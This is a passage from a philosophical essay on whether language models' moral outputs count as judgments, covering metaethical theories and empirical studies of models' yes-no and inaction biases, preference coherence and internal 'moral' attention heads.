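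Users' reactions are harder to interpret. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such programs could induce delusions. Mallory (2023) suggests in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the secretary was engaged in make-believe, and that chatbot outputs in general have no literal meaning but are meaningful within a game of make-believe.

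People can learn real facts through make-believe. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot and learns where the town is. Similarly, a user might pretend that an adviser has condemned his broken promise, and learn how people tend to judge such acts. If he then confesses to the friend's widow because he now believes he did wrong, he is no longer just pretending and has taken the output as a moral claim.

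A user's reply can also show how he understood the output. Someone who answers "No, it wasn't" is treating it as a moral claim, while someone who asks "Who thinks so?" may be treating it as a report. The promise model's training target is a reason to read its output as a report, but the output is worded like a moral claim. Most users never see the training target, so they will probably go by the wording.

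## Whether a model has moral beliefs or attitudes to express

Non-cognitivism treats moral judgments as attitudes, such as disapproval. It doesn't require anyone to detect moral facts, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier for a machine to satisfy, because the machine must have an attitude. On this view, if a model has no attitudes, its output "it is wrong" is neither a moral judgment nor an expression of disapproval. Users who take the wording at face value will still assume that the model has made a moral judgment.

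If a model has no attitudes, its moral claims aren't insincere in the way a football fan's booing is when he secretly admires the referee, because the model isn't hiding a different attitude.

Cognitivists face a milder version of this problem. If the model has no beliefs, they also have to deny that it has judged the man. But a reader can still get a true or false belief from its sentence. On an expressivist view, she gets only a form of words that people use to disapprove of things. She may come to disapprove of the man after reading it, but that attitude is hers rather than the model's.

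### The amoralist

Clara reads the promise story and says that the man acted wrongly. She can explain why, and is good at predicting what other people will condemn. But she would break the same promise tomorrow if it saved her an afternoon, without reluctance or guilt. Philosophers call someone like Clara an amoralist.

Motivational externalists take Clara at her word, because they hold that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong without any motivation to avoid it. Internalists hold that the judgment necessarily brings some motivation, so they must deny that she has judged the act wrong. They might say she is using "wrong" in what Hare called the "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong.

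Michael Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a device that lets him name the colours of things correctly. We might hesitate to say that he has mastered colour words, even if he uses them reliably. Externalists can reply that the comparison assumes what internalists need to prove, that motivation is as important to understanding "wrong" as sight is to understanding "red". The comparison fits a trained model at least as well as it fits Clara, since the model's accuracy is usually the main evidence that it understands moral words.

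Many internalists defend the weaker claim that moral judgments necessarily motivate people only insofar as they are practically rational. This allows for cases such as someone with severe depression who judges that she ought to visit a sick friend but feels no inclination to go. On this view, Clara could be making a real moral judgment and failing to respond to it rationally. This weaker internalism would not by itself rule out moral judgments by a model that was never motivated by its verdicts.

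Externalists have to explain why people's motives usually change when their moral judgments do. They can say that most people want to do whatever is right. Smith objects that a good person cares about her friends directly, and not just because caring about them is right. But engineers could easily build a machine that works as externalists describe, by connecting the promise model to a robot and programming the robot to avoid any act the model labels "wrong". Changing one line of code would make the robot seek out those acts instead, without changing the model's verdicts. An externalist can say that the model still makes the same moral judgments, while an internalist will probably say that it never made any.

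### Beliefs, action-guiding states or neither

A belief-like state here is one that represents an act as wrong and affects what the model infers, such as whether the person who did it owes somebody an apology. An action-guiding state affects what the model does, for instance by making it less likely to help a user break a promise. Neither term implies that the model feels anything.

| What the model has | If moral judgments are beliefs | If moral judgments are attitudes |
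|---|---|---|
| Belief-like states only | It makes a moral judgment, unless strong internalism is true | It makes no moral judgment and resembles Clara |
| Action-guiding states only | It makes no moral judgment, even if it behaves well | It makes a moral judgment if the states amount to disapproval |
| Neither | It makes no moral judgment, but its sentence can be true or false | It makes no moral judgment and expresses no attitude |

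A model with both kinds of state could satisfy either theory, and hybrid expressivism too.

To make a moral judgment, a model must have a belief-like state about the act. If it represents only that seventy people condemned the man, its belief-like state is about those people, and isn't a moral judgment unless wrongness is the same thing as majority disapproval.

A state can guide action without being a moral attitude. A robotic lawnmower steers around flower beds, but it doesn't disapprove of mowing them. Hare and Gibbard would both require more than avoidance. Hare would require the system to prescribe against every relevantly similar act, including acts by others, and Gibbard would require it to plan to blame people for such acts.

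### Dogkas's mechanical expressivism

Dogkas (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, agrees that language models have no attitudes of their own but still gives an expressivist account of their outputs. On this account, the outputs look like statements but express a compressed average of the approval and disapproval of the people who wrote the training text. Dogkas argues that models can't be making moral claims as realists understand them, because they only manipulate symbols and have no causal connection to moral facts.

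People can express attitudes that nobody in the conversation holds. An executor who reads out a dead woman's letter can express her contempt for her brother, even if everyone in the room adores him. But she wrote the letter to express that contempt. The seventy people who condemned the broken promise also have an attitude, but they only answered a survey and didn't ask the model to speak for them. Most people whose writing ends up in training text didn't even answer a survey.

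An averaged attitude is also harder to attribute to anyone than a dead woman's contempt, because it may match nobody's actual attitude. If seventy people disapprove with a strength of 1 and thirty with a strength of 0, the average strength is 0.7, but nobody disapproves with exactly that strength. A parliament's resolution condemning something may also match no single member's feelings, but it still belongs to the members because they agreed to the procedure for passing it. People who write on the internet have made no such agreement to be bound by the average of their attitudes.

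Dogkas also describes the output as the dominant or majority attitude, which is different from the average. In the promise example, the average would be weakened disapproval, while the majority verdict is an unqualified "it is wrong". Dogkas's main worry, that models suppress minority views, depends on the output being closer to the majority verdict.

Another problem with the account is that a model learns to output "the friend is dead" from text in the same way that it learns to output "it is wrong". If training on text is enough to make its moral sentences express averaged attitudes, then by the same reasoning its factual sentences express averaged beliefs. A cognitivist could say that its moral sentences express averaged beliefs too, so the training process gives no reason to prefer expressivism about them.

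In one passage, Dogkas says that the machine "merely simulates the expression of evaluative attitudes", which seems closer to the truth. Dogkas also compares models to mirrors. A mirror can show an angry man's anger without expressing any, and a model's output can similarly be a useful report of what many people disapprove of without expressing disapproval.

### Lu's three conditions

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that an AI would need moral reasoning, moral intentionality and moral reflection to have its own ethics rather than one its designers imposed. Moral reasoning, for Lu, includes working out which principles to follow as well as applying them. Moral intentionality means that the AI intends to do what is right because of principles it has reached by its own reasoning. Moral reflection is the capacity to examine its moral framework and revise it when it finds an inconsistency.

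Lu thinks current models meet none of the three conditions. They produce moral sentences by predicting tokens and can't derive the principles they should follow. When a chatbot refuses to help with a harmful plan, it is following constraints that engineers imposed, much as a driverless car follows preprogrammed rules to avoid pedestrians. A military drone may get better at sparing medics if training rewards it for doing so, but Lu says it has only learned to earn more reward and hasn't revised any moral framework.

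Lu's conditions are functional, meaning that they concern what a system can do and don't require consciousness or human feelings. A functionalist, who holds that a state counts as an intention or a belief because of its causes and effects, can therefore object to Lu's verdict on current models. Engineers trained these models to predict tokens and earn reward, but that doesn't tell us what capacities the models acquired. Children also learn morality partly through praise and punishment, and we don't conclude from this that adults have no ethics of their own.

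Lu's own example strengthens this reply. Lu contrasts AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using brute-force search and human-designed rules. AlphaGo discovered moves that professionals then studied and adopted, and Lu is willing to credit it with insight into the game. But its designers chose its goal, trained it with rewards, and built it to pick the move most likely to win. If a system made this way can have insight into Go, reward training alone doesn't rule out insight into ethics.

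Lu can answer that AlphaGo earned the attribution by producing something new and that language models have not done so in ethics, but this answer needs evidence about what the models can do. Lu cites research showing only a weak correlation between the correctness of models' final answers and that of the intermediate text in which they seem to reason. That is a good reason not to take such text at face value, but it doesn't show that models can't derive or revise a moral principle.

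Meeting the three conditions wouldn't settle whether an AI's judgments were beliefs or attitudes. Lu expects the usual versions of both theories to fit AI badly, because an AI might have an ethics of its own without human-like beliefs, emotions or desires. Gibbard's plan-based expressivism might fit better than Ayer's feeling-based version, since Lu describes moral intentions as plan-like states that can exist without feeling.

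### Whether verdicts survive rewording

Someone who believes the man acted wrongly should answer "yes" to "Was it wrong?" and "no" to "Was it acceptable?" If she answers "no" to both, we don't know what she believes, or whether she has any view. The same applies if her judgment is an attitude rather than a belief.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, asked several language models to imitate or advise people facing realistic dilemmas. Their first study compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. They also worded cases from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in two ways, one asking about doing something and the other about not doing it. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while models tended too strongly to say "no"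 whatever the question. According to PsyPost, this bias appeared across different models, ways of prompting and types of dilemma.

The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested this preference on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend is waiting for permission to put down a badly injured deer, and the model is asked whether to tell him to go ahead. In the other version, the friend will put the deer down unless someone stops him, and the model is asked whether to stop him. Answering "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first case and die in the second. A model that consistently favours one outcome has to give opposite answers to the two questions.

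| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

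The smaller Gemma and Llama models favoured the same outcome no more often than if they had tossed a coin for each answer, which would give the same outcome half the time. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model was much more consistent. The scenarios were unusually hard, since the researchers kept only those on which a language model prompted to follow five different ethical theories gave conflicting answers. On average, the eight models said "no" both times on about 30% of these scenarios and 12% of a random sample of the rejected ones.

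Saying "no" both times can be consistent. Someone might sincerely think we shouldn't interfere with what is about to happen to an animal, whether by stopping a killing or starting one. Many people also judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful omissions. The tendency to say "no" to reversed questions is harder to defend, because approving of an act and opposing it are supposed to be mutually exclusive.

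Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used reversed questions to separate a model's stance from its habits in answering. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of breaking the promise?" 20% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose breaking the promise?" 60% of the time. The first question alone makes the model look firmly against breaking the promise, and the second makes it look mildly in favour. Let p₊ be the probability of an answer that favours breaking the promise when that answer is "yes", and p₋ the probability when it is "no". Huang calculates

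stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and bias = p₊ − p₋.

Here the stance is 0.2 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.2, which is mildly against breaking the promise. The bias is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, a stronger tendency to answer "no". Both numbers can range from −1 to 1.

Huang ran about 1.35 million trials with twenty dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using different reasoning settings. Every combination of model and setting showed some bias, but the causes differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order in which the options were printed. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias in that test, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question asked. Extended reasoning reduced some biases but not others.

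Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not stand. Huang's other results suggest that this conclusion was too pessimistic, at least for newer models. When Huang asked them to rate how acceptable each option was, their ratings stayed fairly stable across 24 versions of the question. When they answered in their own words, they chose one option in 97.5% of responses, clearly enough for two separate judge models to classify the choice. These choices matched the ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87.

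The biases were also largest on dilemmas where a model's ratings were nearly balanced. So these models seem to have stable dispositions on many dilemmas, though yes-or-no questions can hide them.

A moral belief or attitude would produce a stable disposition, but so would accurate prediction of people's answers. If seventy of a hundred people condemn the man however the researcher words the question, a model that predicts them well should be just as consistent. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell the model that all hundred have since excused the man, without giving their reasons. A prediction about the respondents should change completely. A belief about the act might change a little, because other people's opinions can be evidence, but it shouldn't simply match the respondents' new answers.

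### Values, preferences and choices

Clara's answers would pass every test of rewording, since her verdicts are consistent. What she lacks shows up in her choices.

There is little direct evidence on whether models' choices follow their stated values. In the study by Nunes and colleagues, models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire barely predicted even their verdicts on cases. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers told a model to prioritise a particular value and then asked it to donate money. It gave 39% less when told to prioritise preventing harm than when told to prioritise loyalty. This shows that a value in the prompt can affect what a model does in a different task. It doesn't show that the model holds the value, because the researchers supplied it and could have supplied the opposite one.

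When Lee and colleagues asked models to consider moral principles before answering "yes" or "no", the models favoured the same outcome more often. In some cases, they also became more likely to say "yes" both times, so fewer "no" answers didn't always mean better judgment. A model's principles can evidently affect its answers when a user asks for the principles first, but these results don't show whether the principles affect answers unprompted.

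Other researchers test whether a model's choices are consistent, regardless of the values it states. For example, a model that chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They reported that the choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models, and argued that models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

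Coherent choices are some evidence that a model has states that guide its actions, but weak evidence that those states are moral. Deep Blue ranked chess positions very coherently but didn't disapprove of anything. A person's preferences among soups can also be perfectly coherent without being moral. Forced choices can exaggerate how much a model prefers one outcome, because it has to pick something even if its answer depends mostly on wording or order. The outcomes are usually just descriptions, so these experiments may measure what the model says about choices more than what it would do if it had a real promise to keep.

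### What researchers have found inside models

Behaviour alone may not distinguish a belief-like state from a good imitation, so some researchers look for moral judgments in a model's internal numbers. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model that represents each sentence as a list of numbers. They found a pattern in these numbers, a "moral direction", that separated sentences about acts such as helping from sentences about acts such as killing. Scores based on this direction correlated well with people's ratings, although it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation among the sentences used to find it. The researchers said they weren't trying to show that a model understands morality.

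A pattern like this could reflect a general difference between good and bad things, or the presence of words that often appear near "wrong", rather than morality in particular. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested these possibilities in 14 openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words and kept the 227 pairs that five human annotators classified as intended.

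In 80 pairs, the two phrases differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 pairs involved other norms, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. The remaining 40 described things and did not judge anyone's conduct. The researchers showed the model each phrase once followed by "is morally" and once followed by "is", and measured how strongly it favoured words like "good" over words like "wrong" as the next word.

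They focused on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase, and checked how much the answer changed. In each model, they had already selected ten heads that strongly affected moral answers. If those heads responded specifically to moral content, they should account for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence.

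The heads' share was no larger for moral pairs than for other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the share for moral pairs divided by the share for other norms was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Even then, the heads had four to five times the share of ten randomly chosen heads, so they were not just detecting the word "morally". When the prompt ended in "is", they mattered just as much for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

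The models relied on these heads. The researchers tested this on 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, which they hadn't written themselves. Disabling the ten heads removed 37 to 39% of the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

The models could still distinguish moral matters from others. When researchers had them complete phrases with "is a matter of", the models gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen in 81 to 92% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Removing the internal direction that carries this information weakened the moral verdict by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. The models' answers also sometimes treated harm to others as worse than the same harm to oneself, for example when someone fails to fasten a child's seatbelt rather than their own.

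A cognitivist might interpret the shared heads as part of a belief about what is good or bad, with a separate representation of which kind of standard applies. An expressivist might interpret them as a general tendency for or against things. The experiment doesn't support one interpretation over the other. A model that evaluates a theft and a rude remark with the same mechanism could still be making moral judgments, since some psychologists think people use one mechanism for both. Models that had only been pretrained showed much the same pattern, so the shared heads may only predict which evaluative word a writer would use.

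The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may work differently. The researchers also studied how models complete short phrases, not how they answer in conversation or act. In one test, they presented the two versions of each phrase as options and had the model complete "I choose Option". The models usually chose the better version. For moral pairs, though, only six of the 14 models showed a larger drop in this preference from disabling the ten heads than from disabling any of the random sets of heads. In the other eight, the heads that help the model output "wrong" did not clearly guide its choice. This result should matter to an expressivist, because a state that affects someone's verdicts but not their choices looks more like Clara's knowledge of morality than like disapproval.

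## Whether agreement with human intuitions makes a verdict true

Suppose that moral verdicts can be true or false even if the model that outputs them believes nothing. In the promise example, the verdict "it is wrong" agrees with seventy of the hundred readers. If people's intuitions make acts wrong, that agreement could make the verdict true. If intuitions are only evidence about wrongness, the agreement gives some reason to believe the verdict. If intuitions neither make acts wrong nor provide evidence about wrongness, the agreement is information about the readers and not about what the man did.

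### Theories on which human responses make an act wrong

On the simplest form of relativism, an act is wrong relative to a group if most of the group disapprove of it. Only the group's actual responses matter, so a good survey of the group is enough to find out whether an act is wrong relative to it. A relativist can therefore play down the contrast that Talat and colleagues draw between describing moral judgments and making them, since she thinks we find out what is wrong for a group by describing its disapproval. But her view also implies that a minority is always mistaken about what is wrong for its own group, so the first people in a slave-owning society to condemn slavery would have spoken falsely.

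Most philosophers who base morality on human responses avoid this result by appealing to the responses people would have under better conditions. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no stake in the case and no special feelings for anyone in it, and is otherwise a normal person. None of the hundred readers comes close to this, since they don't know why the friend wanted the promise or what the man would have had to give up to keep it. Their answers are at best evidence of how the observer would respond, and poor evidence if the missing facts would change most people's minds.

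David Lewis's 1989 theory is about value rather than wrongness. He says something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible, and that to value something is to want to want it. Unlike the promise survey, a survey designed around this theory would have readers imagine in detail being someone who keeps secret promises and being someone who doesn't, and then report which desires they want to have.

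Michael Smith argues that what is right depends on what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, meaning that we knew all the relevant facts and made no mistakes in our reasoning. He also holds that fully rational people would have to agree. A seventy-to-thirty split among ordinary readers is compatible with his theory, because they are not fully rational. But if they would still disagree when fully rational, then on his theory there is no moral fact about the promise and the model's verdict is false.

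Frank Jackson's moral functionalism gives ordinary opinion a larger role. Jackson starts from what people commonly accept about morality, such as that breaking promises is usually wrong, that wrong acts tend to deserve blame, and that people who judge an act wrong usually have some motive to avoid it. He replaces the moral words in these sentences with blanks, and wrongness is whichever ordinary property fits the blanks for "wrong". What people accept therefore determines which property "wrong" refers to, but an act is wrong because it has that property. Jackson uses the sentences people would accept after a good deal of criticism and debate, which he calls mature folk morality. A survey can capture only part of current folk morality. A language model trained on millions of sentences about promises, blame and excuses might capture much more, so Jackson's theory is more favourable to such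 models than Firth's or Smith's. The debate that leads to mature folk morality would still have to take place.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) describes a constructivist view on which a judgment about what a person has reason to do is true if that person would accept it in reflective equilibrium. In the promise example, whether the man who broke the promise had reason to keep it depends on what he would think after adjusting all his evaluative judgments to one another, and nobody surveyed him. He could also be mistaken, as in Street's example of someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment, who is wrong about this if he would give up the judgment on reflection.

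Response-based theories must also account for changes in attitudes. Suppose the readers' grandchildren come to excuse secretly breaking a promise, and would still excuse it on reflection. If their attitudes then determine what is wrong, the model's verdict that it is wrong becomes false even though the model hasn't changed. Some philosophers avoid this by tying "wrong" permanently to our present attitudes. Street replies that the grandchildren can tie the word to their own attitudes in the same way, and that the two generations would then mean different things by "wrong" rather than disagree.

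### Ross, Audi and Huemer on intuition as evidence

Intuitionists think that moral truths don't depend on our responses, but that intuition can still give us reason to believe them. In 1930 W. D. Ross argued that we have a duty to keep promises unless a weightier duty overrides it. He thought a mature person who considers this principle can see that it is true without proof. But he thought a verdict on a particular act is only probable opinion, because several duties may bear on the act and we have to judge how they balance. The seventy and the thirty might therefore all know that promises matter and disagree about how much this one did. Their survey answers record only their verdicts on the particular act, which Ross trusted less than the principle.

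Ross compared the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people to the perceptions on which scientists rely, and allowed that some of these convictions would turn out to be illusions. Robert Audi, a more recent intuitionist, adds that a self-evident principle need not be obvious. Understanding it properly is enough to justify believing it, but reaching that understanding may take a lot of thought. Both philosophers had in mind people who think carefully, not unselected respondents who answer quickly.

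On Michael Huemer's less demanding view, if something seems true to you, you have some reason to believe it unless you also have a reason to doubt it. So each of the seventy has some reason to think the man acted wrongly, and each of the thirty has some reason to think he didn't. Someone who only reads the model's output has indirect evidence that the act seemed wrong to other people. The model's agreement with those people adds no further evidence that the act was wrong, because its makers trained it to agree with them.

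### Rawls's competent judges

Delphi's makers trace their method to Rawls's 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, which restricts both who counts as a competent judge and which of their judgments count. A competent judge is at least normally intelligent, knows ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, and tries to allow for his own prejudices. He must also be able to imagine each interest at stake as if it were his own. Rawls does not let us choose judges by their verdicts, because he wants their agreement to count in favour of a moral principle, and it couldn't if we had chosen them for already applying that principle.

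Rawls then sets seven conditions on the judgments themselves. The hundred answers clearly fail two of them.

| Rawls's condition | The promise survey |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding either way | Probably met |
| The judge has nothing to gain from the decision | Probably met |
| The case is an actual conflict of interests | Not met, because the story is hypothetical |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak | Not met, because the readers saw only a short story |
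| The judge feels certain | Unknown, because nobody asked |
| Competent judges at other times and places agree | Unknown, and thirty readers already disagree |
| The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles | Met, if the answers are moral intuitions |

The thirty would matter less if none of them were competent judges, but we can't tell from a survey of unselected respondents. The Norm Bank has the same problem, since Jiang and colleagues say that it uses the crowdworkers' judgments as they stand. Many of its Reddit cases describe real quarrels, and so meet one condition that the promise story fails, but usually only one party has given an account.

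Rawls next looks for an "explication" of the considered judgments, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. A trained model resembles an explication in that it supplies verdicts, but it doesn't supply the principles, which Rawls says an average competent person must be able to understand and use.

A good principle must also be able to overturn some of the judgments it was meant to explain. Rawls's example is the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for traits he would have had no matter what he chose. People often break this rule when they blame others, but on reflection they often decide that the rule is right and their blame was mistaken. A model trained to match people's answers has no comparable way to improve on those answers.

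Hare and Peter Singer both accused Rawls of subjectivism. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replies that objectivity requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, in ethics as in science, and that Rawls relies on judgments that competent judges share. Alican (2017), in *Rawls’s Justification Model for Ethics*, objects that the outcome is more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed. Even if O'Neil is right, the reply doesn't apply to a survey that neither selects its judges for competence nor finds a consensus.

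In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls no longer relied on a panel of competent judges. Each person starts from her own considered judgments, leaving out any she made while upset or unsure or when she stood to gain. She then adjusts her judgments and principles to each other until she reaches reflective equilibrium. One of the seventy might end up excusing the man, and a survey taken beforehand would record only her initial judgment. For the constructivist in Street's example, a judgment that survives this process is true because it survives. An intuitionist thinks its survival only gives us a better reason to believe it. The intuitionist therefore has more to explain if two careful people reach different equilibria.

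### From matching labels to being correct

If labels are usually correct but not always, matching them will usually but not always make a model correct. Suppose there are just two possible verdicts on each act. Let a be the share of labels the model matches and r the share of labels that are correct. Assume too that the errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to depart from a mistaken label than from a correct one. The model is then right whenever it matches a correct label or departs from a mistaken one, so the share of its verdicts that are correct is

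ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

If a is 92.8%, as it is for Delphi, and 80% of the labels are correct, the result is 0.928 × 0.8 + 0.072 × 0.2, or about 0.757. The 80% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of labels that are correct (r) | Correct verdicts if a = 0.928 | Correct verdicts if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| 0.80 | 0.757 | 0.800 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
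| 0.30 | 0.329 | 0.300 |

Matching the labels more closely doesn't change the model's accuracy when half of them are correct, and lowers it when fewer than half are. The formula also assumes that there are only two possible verdicts. With three, such as Delphi's "good", "discretionary" and "bad", a model that departs from a mistaken label can easily give the other wrong verdict.

The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. With a at 0.928 and r at 0.8, the model disagrees with 7.2% of the labels. If all of those labels were mistaken, 87.2% of the model's verdicts would be correct, compared with 80% of the labels. If all of them were correct, the figure would be 72.8%. A model that fits patterns across many cases may well avoid the mistakes that annotators make when tired, but it will probably learn a prejudice that most of them share.

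The main difficulty is finding r, because every method of measuring it needs a moral standard from somewhere other than the labels. Engineers can check labels for capital cities against an atlas, but to check the label "wrong", they need to know whether the act was wrong. A second survey would measure how far two groups agree. A panel of ethicists would produce new labels, whose r is also unknown. Engineers could adopt a moral theory and count the labels that agree with it, but the result would be only as reliable as the theory.

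### What order and wording do to moral judgments

Inconsistent answers put an upper limit on r. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. One scenario described a disease expected to kill 800 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 and a programme with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Others read about the same programmes described by how many people would die. A second scenario, about a nuclear meltdown, worked the same way.

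Among philosophers answering their first such question, 79% chose the risky programme when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. If the two wordings describe the same choice and one programme is better, some of these answers must be mistaken. With the wordings weighted equally, 55.5% of the philosophers' answers favoured the risky programme and 44.5% the safe one, so at most 55.5% were correct. For the other academics, the limit is 63%. These limits apply only to these questions. Even if everyone had chosen the same programme under both wordings, they could all have been wrong.

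The two wordings may not describe the same choice. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, switching programmes when the wording changes could be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected answers to the second question as much as the first, and affected experts less, because they know what the numbers are supposed to mean. But answers to the second question moved towards an even split, and experts were no less affected than non-experts.

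The order of the cases also affected participants' answers. When they read about diverting a runaway boxcar with a switch before they read about pushing a man into its path, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad. When they read about the push first, 45% did. Half of all participants were told to consider other versions of the case and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them just as much. Philosophers who specialised in ethics were no less affected, though this comparison included only 99 of them.

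The order in which people see moral cases may also influence the principles they accept. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. An earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012), found that 62% of philosophers accepted this doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. The larger study did not find this effect, with 59% and 62%. If the earlier result were right, it would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, because people would be correcting their judgments with principles that also depended on the order of the cases.

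Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Only wording like that of the disease case had a clearly significant effect on the philosophers. Laypeople were also more willing to let a man divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The overall difference between the groups was not significant, and the researchers didn't correct for testing five effects, so it is unclear how much of an advantage the philosophers had.

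Rawls could dismiss much of this evidence. His 1951 conditions exclude hypothetical cases, and he prefers cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life. Few people have to choose between saving 200 people for certain and gambling on saving 800. But the same conditions exclude most of the vignettes that researchers use to train and test models.

### Mackie's error theory and Street's dilemma

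The best-known defence of error theory is J. L. Mackie's, from 1977. He argued that wrongness would be unlike anything else we know, since merely recognising it would have to give us a reason to act. He also argued that differences between moral codes are easier to explain by people's ways of life. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. If Mackie is right, and the thirty answers of "not wrong" are bare denials, r is 0.3 for the full set of answers and zero for the single majority label.

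Other philosophers use debunking arguments, in which they accept that a verdict might be true but challenge the reason for believing it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give an example based on one by Richard Joyce. If you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it, the belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

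Street argues that evolution puts moral realists in a similar position. Her dilemma has five steps.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgments people make.
2. Realists say that some evaluative truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Either natural selection bears some relation to those truths or it doesn't.
3. If it doesn't, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of our judgments were true.
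4. If it does, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they could detect evaluative truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a better one.
5. So realists must either accept that most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken or defend a bad scientific explanation.

Street supports the first step by pointing out that people almost everywhere think they have reason to survive, to care for their children and to return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. She claims that we inherit basic tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, rather than finished moral judgments, and that these tendencies shape the judgments we later make. If we had evolved like lions, males might feel that circumstances called for killing another male's offspring, and our considered moral judgments would probably be different too.

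One reply to the third step is that people can reason their way out of the values evolution gave them. Street answers that if most of our values are mistaken, we are "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools", because we can only test a value against our other values.

The better hypothesis in the fourth step is that evaluative judgments linked our ancestors' circumstances to useful behaviour. Parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and therefore had more surviving descendants. This hypothesis explains the judgment without assuming it is true. It also explains tendencies many of us now reject, such as favouring our own group over outsiders. A realist who says evolution favoured true judgments needs some other explanation for these tendencies.

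The seventy's verdict is a useful test because nobody would ever have known about the broken promise. A debunker can say that a general disposition to keep promises helped our ancestors cooperate and still operates when no one is watching. A realist can say that a judgment looks less like a product of selection if it survives where it brings no advantage. The debunker's mechanism seems simpler, but deciding between them would take evidence about actual people, which neither side has here.

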